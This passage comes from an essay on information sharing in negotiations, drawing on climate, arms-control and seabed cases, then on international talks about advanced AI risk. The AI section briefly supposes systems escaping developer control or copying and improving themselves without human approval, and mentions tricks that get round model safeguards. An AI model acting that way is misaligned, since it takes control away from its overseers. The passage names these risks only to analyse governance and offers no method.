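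Later events fit Haas's account better. In March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. Within days, the American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. The British government, which had been among the most reluctant, soon called for much deeper cuts. DuPont's work on substitutes also gave it a commercial reason to stop, but that reason predated the panel's report.

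The two explanations are compatible, but they have different consequences for giving the two tasks to different people. A government can leave experts alone and accept their findings if they mainly inform governments, but if they also act as a coalition, it has reason to care who sits on the expert body and how that body words its conclusions.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

Governments show this concern at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the scientific assessment body founded in 1988. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

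In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve a summary on ways to limit climate change. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that they had removed almost three quarters of the text on that subject. Any government could object to a sentence that weakened its position in the climate negotiations, and cutting the sentence was the easiest way to reach consensus.

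Delegates also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a new way of grouping countries could have affected who was expected to cut emissions or pay. The full report kept this material, but ministers were less likely to read it there.

Line-by-line approval is a way to get governments to accept findings they did not produce, by giving them a say in the wording. A government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dispute it later. But the approval process also brings bargaining back into the expert body, at the point where its findings become useful to negotiators.

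The scientists who assess the ozone layer approve their own summary, without a session where governments edit it. Climate experts might lose their governments' support if they did the same. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, while fossil fuels are part of almost every economy, so a sentence about a country's emissions has much higher financial stakes.

### Closed doors and accountability

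People searching for joint gains cannot speak freely in public. *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin 2013), a report by a task force of the American Political Science Association, supports both private meetings and a formal role for nonpartisan experts before politicians draft specific proposals. In private, negotiators have less need to pose for their supporters and more freedom to think. The task force limits this argument to cases where all parties could gain. Privacy helps little if one party gains more from deadlock, for instance because blocking a deal wins votes.

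In a 1979 laboratory study, Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and Scott Britton found that negotiators bargained more distributively and reached lower joint outcomes when the people they represented were watching.

But privacy also makes it easier to reach agreements that harm other people. Mansbridge and Martin acknowledge that a deal may harm those who aren't represented, such as future generations and people with insecure jobs. Scharpf and Mohr think that negotiating groups are even more likely than individuals to ignore harm to outsiders, because agreement is difficult enough without considering anyone else. If A and B agree to catch more fish than the stocks can replace, they may both gain while a neighbour left out of the talks loses.

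Secrecy can also make it harder for negotiators to win the approval they need later. The United States, Japan, the members of the European Union and other governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely in secret from 2008 to 2010. Leaked drafts added to suspicions about internet surveillance and access to medicines, and protests spread across Europe after the signing. In July 2012, the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39. Secrecy was not the only objection, but members of parliament had little reason to defend compromises they had not seen being made.

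An elected body can vote on the final agreement, but if it can only say yes or no, it may not learn which alternatives the negotiators rejected. The searchers could publish the options they considered and the reasons for and against each, without saying who said what. The public would then have more to judge by, and rival bargainers would learn less about each party's priorities than they would from a record with names. Many private meetings use a similar arrangement, the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker.

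Anonymity protects a party only if several others could have made the same suggestion. If a published list includes an option that would suit just one country, the other governments can guess who suggested it. That country's searcher must then keep quiet, reveal the country's interest, or find someone all sides trust to propose the option.

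## Revealing information in part, on condition or to a third party

A government that cannot find suitable searchers, or does not trust the other side's searchers to keep quiet, can have the same negotiators handle both joint problem-solving and bargaining, and try to control what the others learn. Its negotiators can disclose information in small amounts, convey it through their offers, confide in a mediator, or disclose it only if the others accept conditions.

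### A little at a time

Two parties that do not trust each other can exchange information in small steps, each waiting for a similar disclosure from the other before continuing. Suppose A and B have ten pairs of fish stocks to divide, each worth a tenth as much as the pair in the two-issue example, and settle one pair at a time. Under the simplified game's payoffs, a party that is open about one pair while the other withholds loses half a point instead of 5, and the deceiver gains 1 point. If the victim notices and stops being open, the deceiver then loses 1 point on every remaining pair, so deception leaves it worse off overall when at least two pairs remain.

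Nobody can punish a deception in the last pair of disclosures, so each party has a reason to deceive there and, by backward induction, in every earlier pair. Gradual exchange therefore works better when the parties expect to meet again or do not know how many rounds remain. They must also be able to notice a deception before the next round, which is easier with catch records than with priorities.

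Some secrets cannot be divided into small pieces. If the metallurgist Les Winston had explained half of his second process, the company's engineers might have worked out the rest. The parties also give up any trades between pairs if they settle each pair as they go, but leaving everything open until the end lets each party use all it has learned at once.

The United States and the Soviet Union gradually shared more information about their nuclear weapons over fifteen years. In the first strategic arms talks, which ended in 1972, Soviet negotiators would not supply figures for their weapons, and both sides worked from American estimates. For the 1979 treaty, the two governments exchanged totals for each category of weapon. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, they also exchanged the missiles' locations and accepted inspections. The earlier exchanges probably made the later ones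 easier, although the change of leadership in Moscow may have mattered more.

### Proving a range instead of a figure

A party with evidence can choose to show only part of it. For example, a seller with no costs makes a single offer to a buyer whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The seller does best by asking 50, which a buyer with a value of 40 refuses. If this buyer proves that its value is exactly 40, the seller asks 40 and the buyer gains nothing. But if it proves only that its value is below 50, the seller does best by asking 25, and the buyer gains 15.

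*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives a general result for a party whose counterpart would take the whole gain if fully informed. Under fairly standard assumptions, the party can do practically as well by choosing what evidence to show as by committing in advance to the best possible disclosure policy. However, this is only one possible equilibrium. In others, the party is worse off than if it had no evidence to show, for example because a seller assumes that a buyer who shows nothing has a high value.

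### Several offers at once

Negotiators can also learn each other's priorities without either side stating them. One side makes several offers that it values equally, known as *multiple equivalent simultaneous offers* (MESOs), and lets the other choose. *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, advises negotiators to prepare these offers by giving points to every possible term and putting together three packages with roughly equal totals.

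In the two-issue example, A could offer B these three:

| A's offer | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A takes issue 1, B takes issue 2 | 60 | 60 |
| A takes 60 per cent of each issue | 60 | 40 |
| A takes half of issue 1 and three quarters of issue 2 | 60 | 35 |

B chooses the full trade, so A learns that B cares more about issue 2. B learns even more about A, because if B believes that A likes the first two offers equally, then 40 per cent of issue 1 must be worth as much to A as 60 per cent of issue 2, which means A values issue 1 one and a half times as highly. But neither learns the other's no-agreement value. A could have made the same offers whether its minimum was 30 or 55, and B knows only that A would accept 60.

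B could choose the second offer to disguise its priorities, but if A accepts that choice, B gets 40 points instead of 60. This protects A only if the offers are firm. The Program on Negotiation also suggests that the other side may pick a package as the starting point for further talks, in which case B would lose much less by choosing misleadingly. A can disguise its priorities too, by making offers it does not value equally, at the risk that B will choose the one A likes least.

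The method does not determine how A and B divide the value. A could instead make offers worth 70 to itself, such as issue 1 and a quarter of issue 2, which leaves B with 45. *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments comparing a choice of first offers with a single package. Negotiators who offered a choice did better for themselves, partly because recipients saw them as sincerely trying to reach an agreement. They also reached higher joint outcomes and created a more cooperative climate.

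Making several offers at once leads to higher joint outcomes because the recipient is more likely to find at least one that is an attractive place to start. If A chose one of its three offers at random, B would get 45 points on average, but B gets 60 when it can choose among all three. B would have this advantage even if A learned nothing about B's priorities from the choice.

When one of ten governments offers three packages, the other nine may prefer different ones, and everyone can see who prefers what. The delegation making the offer may also find it harder to get three packages approved at home than one.

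### Letting events decide

When parties disagree about the future, they can agree on *contingent terms*, which depend on what happens. The mining company in Bac's example tells the host government to expect modest profits. Suppose the company puts the chance of a rich deposit at 20 per cent, while the government puts it at 60. The company will pay at most 30 in tax and the government wants at least 50, so no fixed sum suits both. But they can agree on a tax of 10 if the deposit is ordinary and 90 if it is rich. The company then expects to pay 26 and the government expects to receive 58.

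The offer also tests the company's honesty. If the company privately shares the government's forecast, it expects to pay 58 and will resist the offer. An honest company might also resist because it could not afford the risk. The government learns something from either response, without seeing the company's geological data.

Part of the apparent gain is illusory, because the two forecasts cannot both be right. Whoever guessed wrong may want to reopen the agreement, and a government is hard to hold to terms it regrets. The parties also need to tie the terms to an event that both can observe and neither can control. For example, a company taxed on its profits can move them to a subsidiary abroad. A tax on the quantity of metal extracted is harder to avoid but follows profits less closely.

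### Confiding in a mediator

Parties can tell a mediator what they would not tell each other. The game theorist Roger Myerson showed that this can help even if the mediator has no money, power or information of its own. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested the idea with a model by Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani.

Two players have 100 points to share. Each is strong or weak, with even odds, and only the player knows which. If they fight, only 70 points remain. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and two equal players get 35 each. Before proposing a division, the mediator asks each player in confidence how strong it is, then follows a plan that both know:

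- If both claim to be weak, the mediator proposes an equal split.
- If only one claims to be strong, the mediator proposes 70 to 30 in that player's favour five times out of eight, and otherwise an equal split.
- If both claim to be strong, the mediator proposes an equal split half the time. Otherwise it refuses to mediate and they fight.

A weak player averages 43.75 points whether it lies or tells the truth, so it has no reason to lie. The refusals help deter lying because a weak player who claims to be strong may end up fighting a strong one. A strong player who is offered an equal split cannot tell what the opponent said. The opponent has a three-in-seven chance of being weak, so fighting is worth 50 points on average, the same as accepting. If the player knew that the opponent was weak, it would fight, because fighting would be worth 70 points. By keeping the players uncertain, the mediator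 avoids a fight in seven cases out of eight, which is more than they could achieve by talking directly.

In the experiment, 144 people played the game both with direct messages and with a computer as mediator. Weak players admitted their weakness to the mediator 57 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent in direct messages. In a version where only a third of players were strong, the figures were 64 and 30 per cent. Yet mediation did not make peace more frequent in either version.

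Casella and colleagues trace this partly to how finely balanced the plan is. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who is offered an equal split is more likely to face a weak opponent than the plan allows for, and does better by fighting. Individual players lost little by their mistakes, but the mistakes led to many more fights. Untrained participants who took the mediator's role did no better than the computer.

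A real mediator can adapt when people do not behave as planned, so the failure of one fixed plan does not show that mediation is useless. But treaty talks may not meet the theory's conditions. The mediator has to be willing to walk away, which is difficult for a conference chair whose job is to deliver a treaty. In a similar model, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found that a mediator cannot improve on direct talks if each party's secret is its own cost of conflict, rather than its strength, which also affects what the other party would get from a fight. A government's private eagerness for an agreement is closer to a secret cost than to a secret strength.

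Parties can lie to a mediator as well as to each other. A mediator who only listens and makes proposals plays the same role as the coordinator in the revelation principle, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit applies to mediated talks too. Mediators can exceed it only by contributing something more, such as money or a way to check what the parties tell them.

### The single text at Camp David

In September 1978, President Carter brought the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David. Their early meetings went badly, and for most of the thirteen days the Americans dealt with each side separately. They used a method that Roger Fisher had recommended, the *single negotiating text*. The mediator writes a draft and asks each side what is wrong with it, without asking either to accept it. After many rounds of criticism and redrafting, the mediator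 presents a final version that the parties can only accept or reject. Fisher and Ury count about 23 drafts at Camp David.

Under this procedure, neither side has to make concessions to the other, because the text belongs to the mediator. Each can object to a passage without saying what it would accept instead, and the objections show the mediator which points matter most. Egypt insisted on sovereignty over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, while Israel was most concerned about an attack from there. The two countries agreed that Egypt would recover all of the Sinai and keep much of it free of major military forces. They signed a peace treaty in March 1979.

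The United States helped Israel to replace its Sinai airbases and gave large amounts of aid to both countries, so we cannot tell from Camp David what Carter's single text achieved by itself. A second agreement, on Palestinian self-government, remained vague and largely failed. Carter and Begin disagreed afterwards about how long a settlement freeze Begin had promised.

#### How parties can manipulate a neutral procedure

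Even when the text is neutral, the parties may still criticize it dishonestly. Barzanti and Mastroleo (2012), in *An Improved Two-Party Negotiation Over Continues Issues Method Secure Against Manipulatory Behavior*, examined a mathematical version of the single text. In each round, the parties tell the mediator which way they want the draft to move. The mediator announces the direction halfway between their answers and moves the draft that way until one of them wants to stop.

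This procedure reveals the answers it is supposed to protect, because a party that knows its own answer and the halfway direction can work out the other's. That party can then use this knowledge to misstate its own preferences.

In a worked example, two countries decide how much to catch from a stock of 10 units of fish. Each values its own catch and the fish left in the sea, but A cares more than B about what is left. If both are honest, A catches 1.14 units and B catches 1.29. If A pretends to care as little as B about the remaining stock, A's catch rises to 1.74 and B's falls to 1.26. A prefers this result even though fewer fish remain. B can misstate its preferences too, but if both do, both end up worse off than if both had been honest, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

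The proposed remedy is for each party to give partly random answers, which make it harder for the other to work out its preferences. In simulations, the draft still ended very close to the Pareto frontier. When the mediator stopped after five consecutive failed attempts to improve the draft, the remaining distance to the frontier averaged 1.6 per cent of the original distance. However, random answers only hide information and do not give a party a reason to centre its answers on its true preferences.

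In *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (2018), Barzanti and Mastroleo argue that no redesign can entirely remove the incentive to misreport preferences. They consider two-party methods that start from a fallback position and always end on the efficient frontier, as determined by the preferences the parties report. At least one party can gain by misreporting if it knows the other's preferences. When there are more than two parties and one of them cannot manipulate the method alone, the others can do so by acting as a single party. The result resembles Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards voters for misstating their preferences.

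Some methods withstand manipulation better than others. In the two-issue example, Nash's bargaining solution gives A and B 60 points each. If A reports the fourth power of each of its gains, which makes it look much keener to gamble than it is, the solution gives A 70 and B 45. A has taken points from B, but the agreement is still on the true frontier. If B exaggerates in the same way, the two distortions cancel and both get 60 again. But in the fish example, the lies also lead to agreements that both sides would like to change.

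These results assume that the manipulator knows the other side's preferences, which is less likely in a large conference than between neighbours.

### A neutral model of seabed mining

A third party can also supply information the negotiators lack. From 1973 to 1982, about 150 governments negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. One of the hardest questions was how much companies should pay to mine metal-rich nodules on the deep ocean floor, which the UN General Assembly had declared the common heritage of mankind. Developing countries wanted large payments to a new international authority, but industrial countries feared these would make mining unprofitable. Nobody had mined the nodules commercially, and the companies with the best cost estimates had reason to inflate them.

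A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of the costs and revenues of a mining project. Fisher and Ury describe how it affected the talks. India had proposed an initial fee of $60 million for each site, and the United States wanted no initial fee. The model indicated that a company paying so much, years before it earned anything, could hardly afford to mine. India's representative said he would reconsider. But the model also indicated that companies could afford some initial fee. The American delegation, which had relied mostly on the companies for information, then changed its position.

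In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) examined this and three other cases in which models entered complex negotiations. When negotiators consider a model independent and credible, they can use it to learn, identify possible joint gains and test proposals on common ground. They can also cite its calculations to abandon an entrenched position without appearing weak or seeming to concede to an opponent.

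The model made the companies' private information less important without requiring anyone to disclose it. The governments did not have to reveal their minimum terms either. They still had to bargain over the size of the payments, but could now see roughly how each proposal would affect a mining project.

The resulting agreement combined contingent terms with a choice of packages. A company could pay a royalty of 5 per cent of the metals' market value for ten years and 12 per cent after that. Or it could pay a lower royalty plus a share of its net proceeds, with the share starting at 35 per cent and rising with the return on its investment to as much as 70 per cent. A company that really expected modest profits could choose the second arrangement without proving its forecast.

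As Sebenius (1984) recounts in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, the United States then rejected the results of the talks. The Reagan administration objected to much more than the payments, including the powers of the new authority and rules that required companies to share technology. This fits Sebenius's 1982 caution that a model may be irrelevant when the negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. In 1994, governments replaced the detailed payment terms with general principles before any company had used them. The authority has since commissioned a new comparison of payment systems, published in MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022).

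### Disclosure on condition

A party may be willing to reveal what it knows if the others first bind themselves not to exploit it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how much such commitments could achieve in principle. Its example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Country 2 may have a strong or a weak army, and it has a secret weak point. Country 1 can offer a division of the territory, and if country 2 refuses, they go to war. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find the weak point.

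Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war costs each side 10, and a strong country 2 wins four times out of five. War is then worth 70 to country 2 and 10 to country 1. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes an offer that only a weak country 2 would accept, and a strong country 2 goes to war. If country 2 proves its strength by allowing the inspection, country 1 will offer just 70, the value of fighting. Country 2 would gain nothing and expose its weak point, so it refuses. They fight, although a division of 80 to 20 would leave each of them 10 points better off.

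Under conditional disclosure, however, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 is already bound to offer 80 and leave the weak point alone, and country 1 is bound only if country 2 is bound to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that parties with such commitments can reach any efficient agreement in which each party gets, given what it knows, at least what it could secure if the others joined to punish it. This avoids the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit because the parties prove their private information rather than merely reporting it.

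The result rests on strong assumptions:

- The parties can prove the information that matters, and cannot fake it.
- Each can make a commitment that it cannot later break.
- Each can read the others' commitments before disclosing anything, and make its own depend on them.
- They can punish a party that refuses to join, without revealing their own secrets to it.

Even then, the parties have to choose among many efficient agreements, so the distributive conflict moves to the choice of commitments.

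Conditions that refer to each other can also cause deadlock, with each party waiting for the other. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this for computer programs that negotiate on their owners' behalf and can run each other's code. Each program tests whether the other would cooperate with it, but with a small probability it discloses and cooperates without testing. This prevents deadlock but creates a small chance that another program exploits it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither present-day AI systems nor human institutions can read and trust each other's commitments to this degree.

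*Secure multi-party computation*, a cryptographic technique, lets several parties calculate a result from their combined private data, with each learning only the result. Danish sugar beet farmers used it in 2008 to trade production contracts. They did not want Danisco, the only company that bought their beets, to see their bids, because the bids would have revealed how profitable each farm was. The computation produced a market price while keeping the bids secret.

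A computation of this kind can replace a trusted mediator, but it cannot verify that the data are true. With over a thousand farmers bidding, a single false bid could hardly move the price, so they had little reason to lie. Two governments that enter their priorities into a similar system have as much reason to misstate them as they would with a human mediator.

An inspection that verifies facts can also show a government where its rival is weak, and no court can reliably make that government keep a promise not to attack. It is therefore better for inspectors not to learn sensitive information in the first place. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a challenge inspection may cover equipment and remove documents unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

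From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed a similar method for checking plutonium from nuclear warheads. An instrument would measure a sealed container and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors could confirm the plutonium was there without learning the warhead's design. The inspectors had to be sure that the instrument was not rigged to show green, and the warhead's owner that it was not recording secrets. Each side therefore wanted to examine the device thoroughly without letting the other have it alone beforehand. The partners built working prototypes, but the two governments never put the system into use.

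## Agreements on the risks of advanced AI

Governments have begun to negotiate about advanced AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are building these systems. Governments fear that people will use them to attack computer networks or make weapons, and that developers will lose control of them. These talks are a hard case of the negotiator's dilemma, because the parties need to share knowledge about a technology in which they are also competing.

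### What governments could gain and what they would divide

Several joint gains are possible:

- *Fewer accidents.* A system that spreads harmful software or escapes its developer's control could damage networks in every country, so each country benefits when the others are careful.
- *Shared incident reports.* A developer that learns how another's system failed can look for the same fault in its own.
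- *Safety methods.* Once one country has found a reliable way to test or control a system, others can copy it cheaply.
- *Ways to verify limits.* Two countries that would each accept a limit if the other kept it need some means of checking.

Limits on AI also raise distributive questions about who slows down and by how much, who keeps a lead, who pays for testing and inspection, and who gets access to the best chips and models. The answers depend largely on the kind of limit. Suppose country A is a year ahead of country B. If both stop work for six months, A keeps its lead. If both stop at a certain level of capability, A has to stop first and B can catch up. If each may use the same number of chips, the country with the better chips stays ahead. A and B could agree entirely about the danger and still argue over which of these limits to adopt.

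Countries without a large AI company have little AI development to slow down. An accident could still harm them, and many want cheap access to the technology. They could support safety rules in return for access to models or computing power, much as poorer countries hope to trade pathogen data for vaccines. But they have less to offer in AI talks, because the leading countries can mostly build AI systems without their help.

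### Which information others can exploit

Talks on these questions draw on five kinds of information, some much riskier to share than others.

| Information | What it helps the parties do | How others could exploit it | A safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Make everyone's systems less dangerous | Use them to build better products | Publish methods that add little capability |
| Incident details | Avoid repeating a failure | Assign blame, find weak points | Send a brief warning first and the causes later |
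| Capability levels | Set limits and check them | Learn how close the race is | Report only that a system has crossed a threshold |
| Security weaknesses | Repair flaws that several systems share | Attack before the repair | Warn only those who can repair the flaw |
| Military uses | Avoid an accidental war | Plan how to defeat the system | Agree on rules of conduct |

*Safety findings* are usually the least dangerous to share, but some also make systems more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly as a step towards controlling more capable systems. Five years later, OpenAI used a form of this method to build ChatGPT. In 2025, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined which areas of safety research rival states could work on together. They asked whether cooperation would speed up development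 of the most capable systems, help one side catch up, expose secrets or give one side a chance to do harm. They judged verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable areas.

Incident details can embarrass the party that reveals them. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, has proposed mandatory incident reports on the model of civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. American aviation also has a voluntary system, through which NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others since 1976. The aviation regulator does not learn who sent them, and waives some penalties for people who report promptly. The offer is attractive because the regulator might otherwise discover and punish the mistake, but nobody has that power over rival governments.

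*Security weaknesses* give governments reasons both to share information and to withhold it. A trick that gets round one model's safeguards may work on several others, so a warning helps all their developers, but anyone who learns the trick can use it until the developers fix the flaw. Governments also collect software flaws for spying. American agencies decide case by case whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days.

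*Military uses* are the hardest to discuss in detail. Two armed forces may both want assurance that no machine will start a war between them, but describing how a system selects targets would help an enemy deceive it. They can agree on a rule without describing their systems, though each then has little means of checking that the other follows it.

*Capability levels* pose a less obvious danger, which economists and philosophers have studied with models of a technological race.

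### Race models

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 working paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its system causes no disaster.

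A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. The value of a rival's safe victory depends on the *enmity* between the teams, *e*. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. At *e* = 0.5, it thinks a rival's victory is half as good as its own.

If two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to the maximum of 1. For example, if the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.2. Winning at 0.2 would be worth 0.2 to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth the same (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the rival would have a reason.

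The table gives the model's average risk of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that danger grows as teams learn more about their rivals and themselves. In these figures, the extra danger comes from teams learning their own strength. A team that knows it is weak has little chance unless it neglects safety, and stronger teams neglect it too to avoid being overtaken. Real developers already have a fair idea of their own strength. If they also learn their rival's strength, the average risk stays the same at full enmity and falls at half enmity.

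But the average combines very different results for close and unequal races. Suppose *e* is 1 and both teams have a capability of about 0.9. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 55 per cent. If they discover that they are level, the risk rises to almost 100 per cent, because neither dares to take any precautions. If the weaker team's capability is only 0.2, learning each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 55 to 30 per cent, because the leader finds out that it can take precautions and still win.

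Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later extended the analysis to races in which a small lead improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They found the same two opposing effects. Disclosure reduces the risk overall when capability matters a lot relative to corner-cutting and small leads are not decisive, but it tends to increase the risk when a slight advantage is likely to decide the race.

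In both models, the race happens once, a disaster harms everyone equally, and safety never helps a team win, although in reality customers may prefer a reliable product. The most important simplification is that the teams cannot negotiate. Two teams that have already agreed on a minimum level of safety, and can check it, have less to fear from learning that they are evenly matched. Governments would therefore do better to exchange capability figures as part of an agreement on limits than before negotiating one, but they can hardly choose a sensible limit without some idea of how capable each of them is.

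A safety method can also reduce risk less than its inventors hope. Suppose a new method halves the risk of disaster at any given speed, and a developer responds by working so fast that the risk doubles. The risk is then as high as before, and the world faces it sooner. Sharing methods is still often worthwhile, but it does not replace an agreement on how much risk developers may take.

### Panels, institutes and unofficial dialogues

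Several forums separate joint problem-solving from bargaining by giving the problem-solving to experts. The clearest example is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023. Independent researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, write the report and published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. It summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. This gives governments a common account of published research, but the report makes no policy recommendations and does not address who should slow down.

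The United Nations General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They are to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI, so it avoids the most sensitive information but also leaves out some of the worst dangers. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against.

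National AI institutes work more closely with the systems themselves. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China, launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024. In an early exercise, testers from several countries ran the same tests on a Meta model that anyone can download, so no company had to reveal secrets. They learned how much small differences in method can change the results. Some institutes also test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements with the developers, which lets them learn more but limits what they can share.

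Since 2023, leading Chinese and Western scientists, among them Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, have met unofficially at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. As in Kelman's workshops, the participants can explore such ideas because their statements don't bind their governments. For the same reason, their proposal does not settle who would check compliance with the red lines or what would happen to a country that crossed them.

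AI experts are harder to separate from the bargainers than atmospheric scientists were in the talks on CFCs. Company engineers helped to assess substitutes for CFCs too, but scientists outside the companies could measure the ozone layer themselves. Much of what anyone knows about the newest AI systems comes from the competing companies that built them. An engineer who explains why a safeguard failed may show a rival how the system works. An engineer who says a test is too expensive may be right, or may want to avoid delaying a release.

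Each of these bodies gives up some information in return for independence. Academics who rely on published research learn about new systems late. Institutes with early access depend on permission that developers can withdraw. Scientists who advise governments also have their own loyalties. DonanımHaber reports that Gao Wen, who directs a large Chinese laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters most. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. This view may be sincere, but it also suits a country trying to catch up.

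### The summits and the UN dialogue

The AI summits began with what everyone could accept and left most of the distributive bargaining for later. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that the most capable AI systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which set no limits and so put neither at a disadvantage.

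In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company chose its own thresholds, much as each government sets its own climate target under the Paris Agreement. This avoided an argument over a common standard, but it let a company choose a threshold that would hardly constrain it. The companies also mostly judged for themselves whether they had reached a threshold. The public gained information about how developers intended to manage risk.

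Later summits gave more attention to economic benefits and access. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that China, India and dozens of other countries supported. In New Delhi a year later, India made wider access to computing power and other AI resources a main theme. More countries could gain from that agenda, but it did little to settle how leading developers should share the burden of caution.

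The United Nations also put joint problem-solving before bargaining. Under the same resolution of August 2025, the scientific panel presents its findings to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments and others discuss the findings, and the two co-chairs write a summary. Delegates don't have to negotiate an agreed text line by line, so they have less reason to fight over wording than at the IPCC. The summary is not binding. The Dialogue can show where governments agree, but it has no procedure for deciding who must slow down or pay.

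#### Rules for an unknown leader

Fast change in AI weakens the case for leaving the division of gains and losses until later. Suppose two countries consider a rule that the first to reach a dangerous level of capability must pause. The rule is worth 20 points to each because it makes a disaster less likely. The leader loses 40 by pausing, and the follower gains 20 by catching up. A country with an even chance of leading expects to gain 10 points overall, so it accepts. A country that puts its chance of leading above two thirds expects to lose, so it refuses.

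The United States probably thinks its chance is higher than that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If he is right, the countries already know too much about their positions to accept this rule.

Fast change can also restore uncertainty about who will lead, since a new method may let a follower overtake. But the parties have to agree while they are still unsure, and treaty talks usually take years, whereas developers release new models every few months. By the time negotiators settled a rule for one generation of systems, they would probably know whom it favoured.

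Rules about more distant events may be easier to agree on. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits reach a substantial share of the world's output. No company had such profits, so companies would give up little by making the promise. But the clause covers only how to divide future wealth, not who should be careful in the meantime. A company that later became that rich might also be powerful enough to ignore the promise.

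### The United States and China

The two leading countries cannot postpone the division so easily. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the Americans proposed that the two countries tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that issue.

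On 25 September, the White House announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the official wording. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both versions describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The official wording does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

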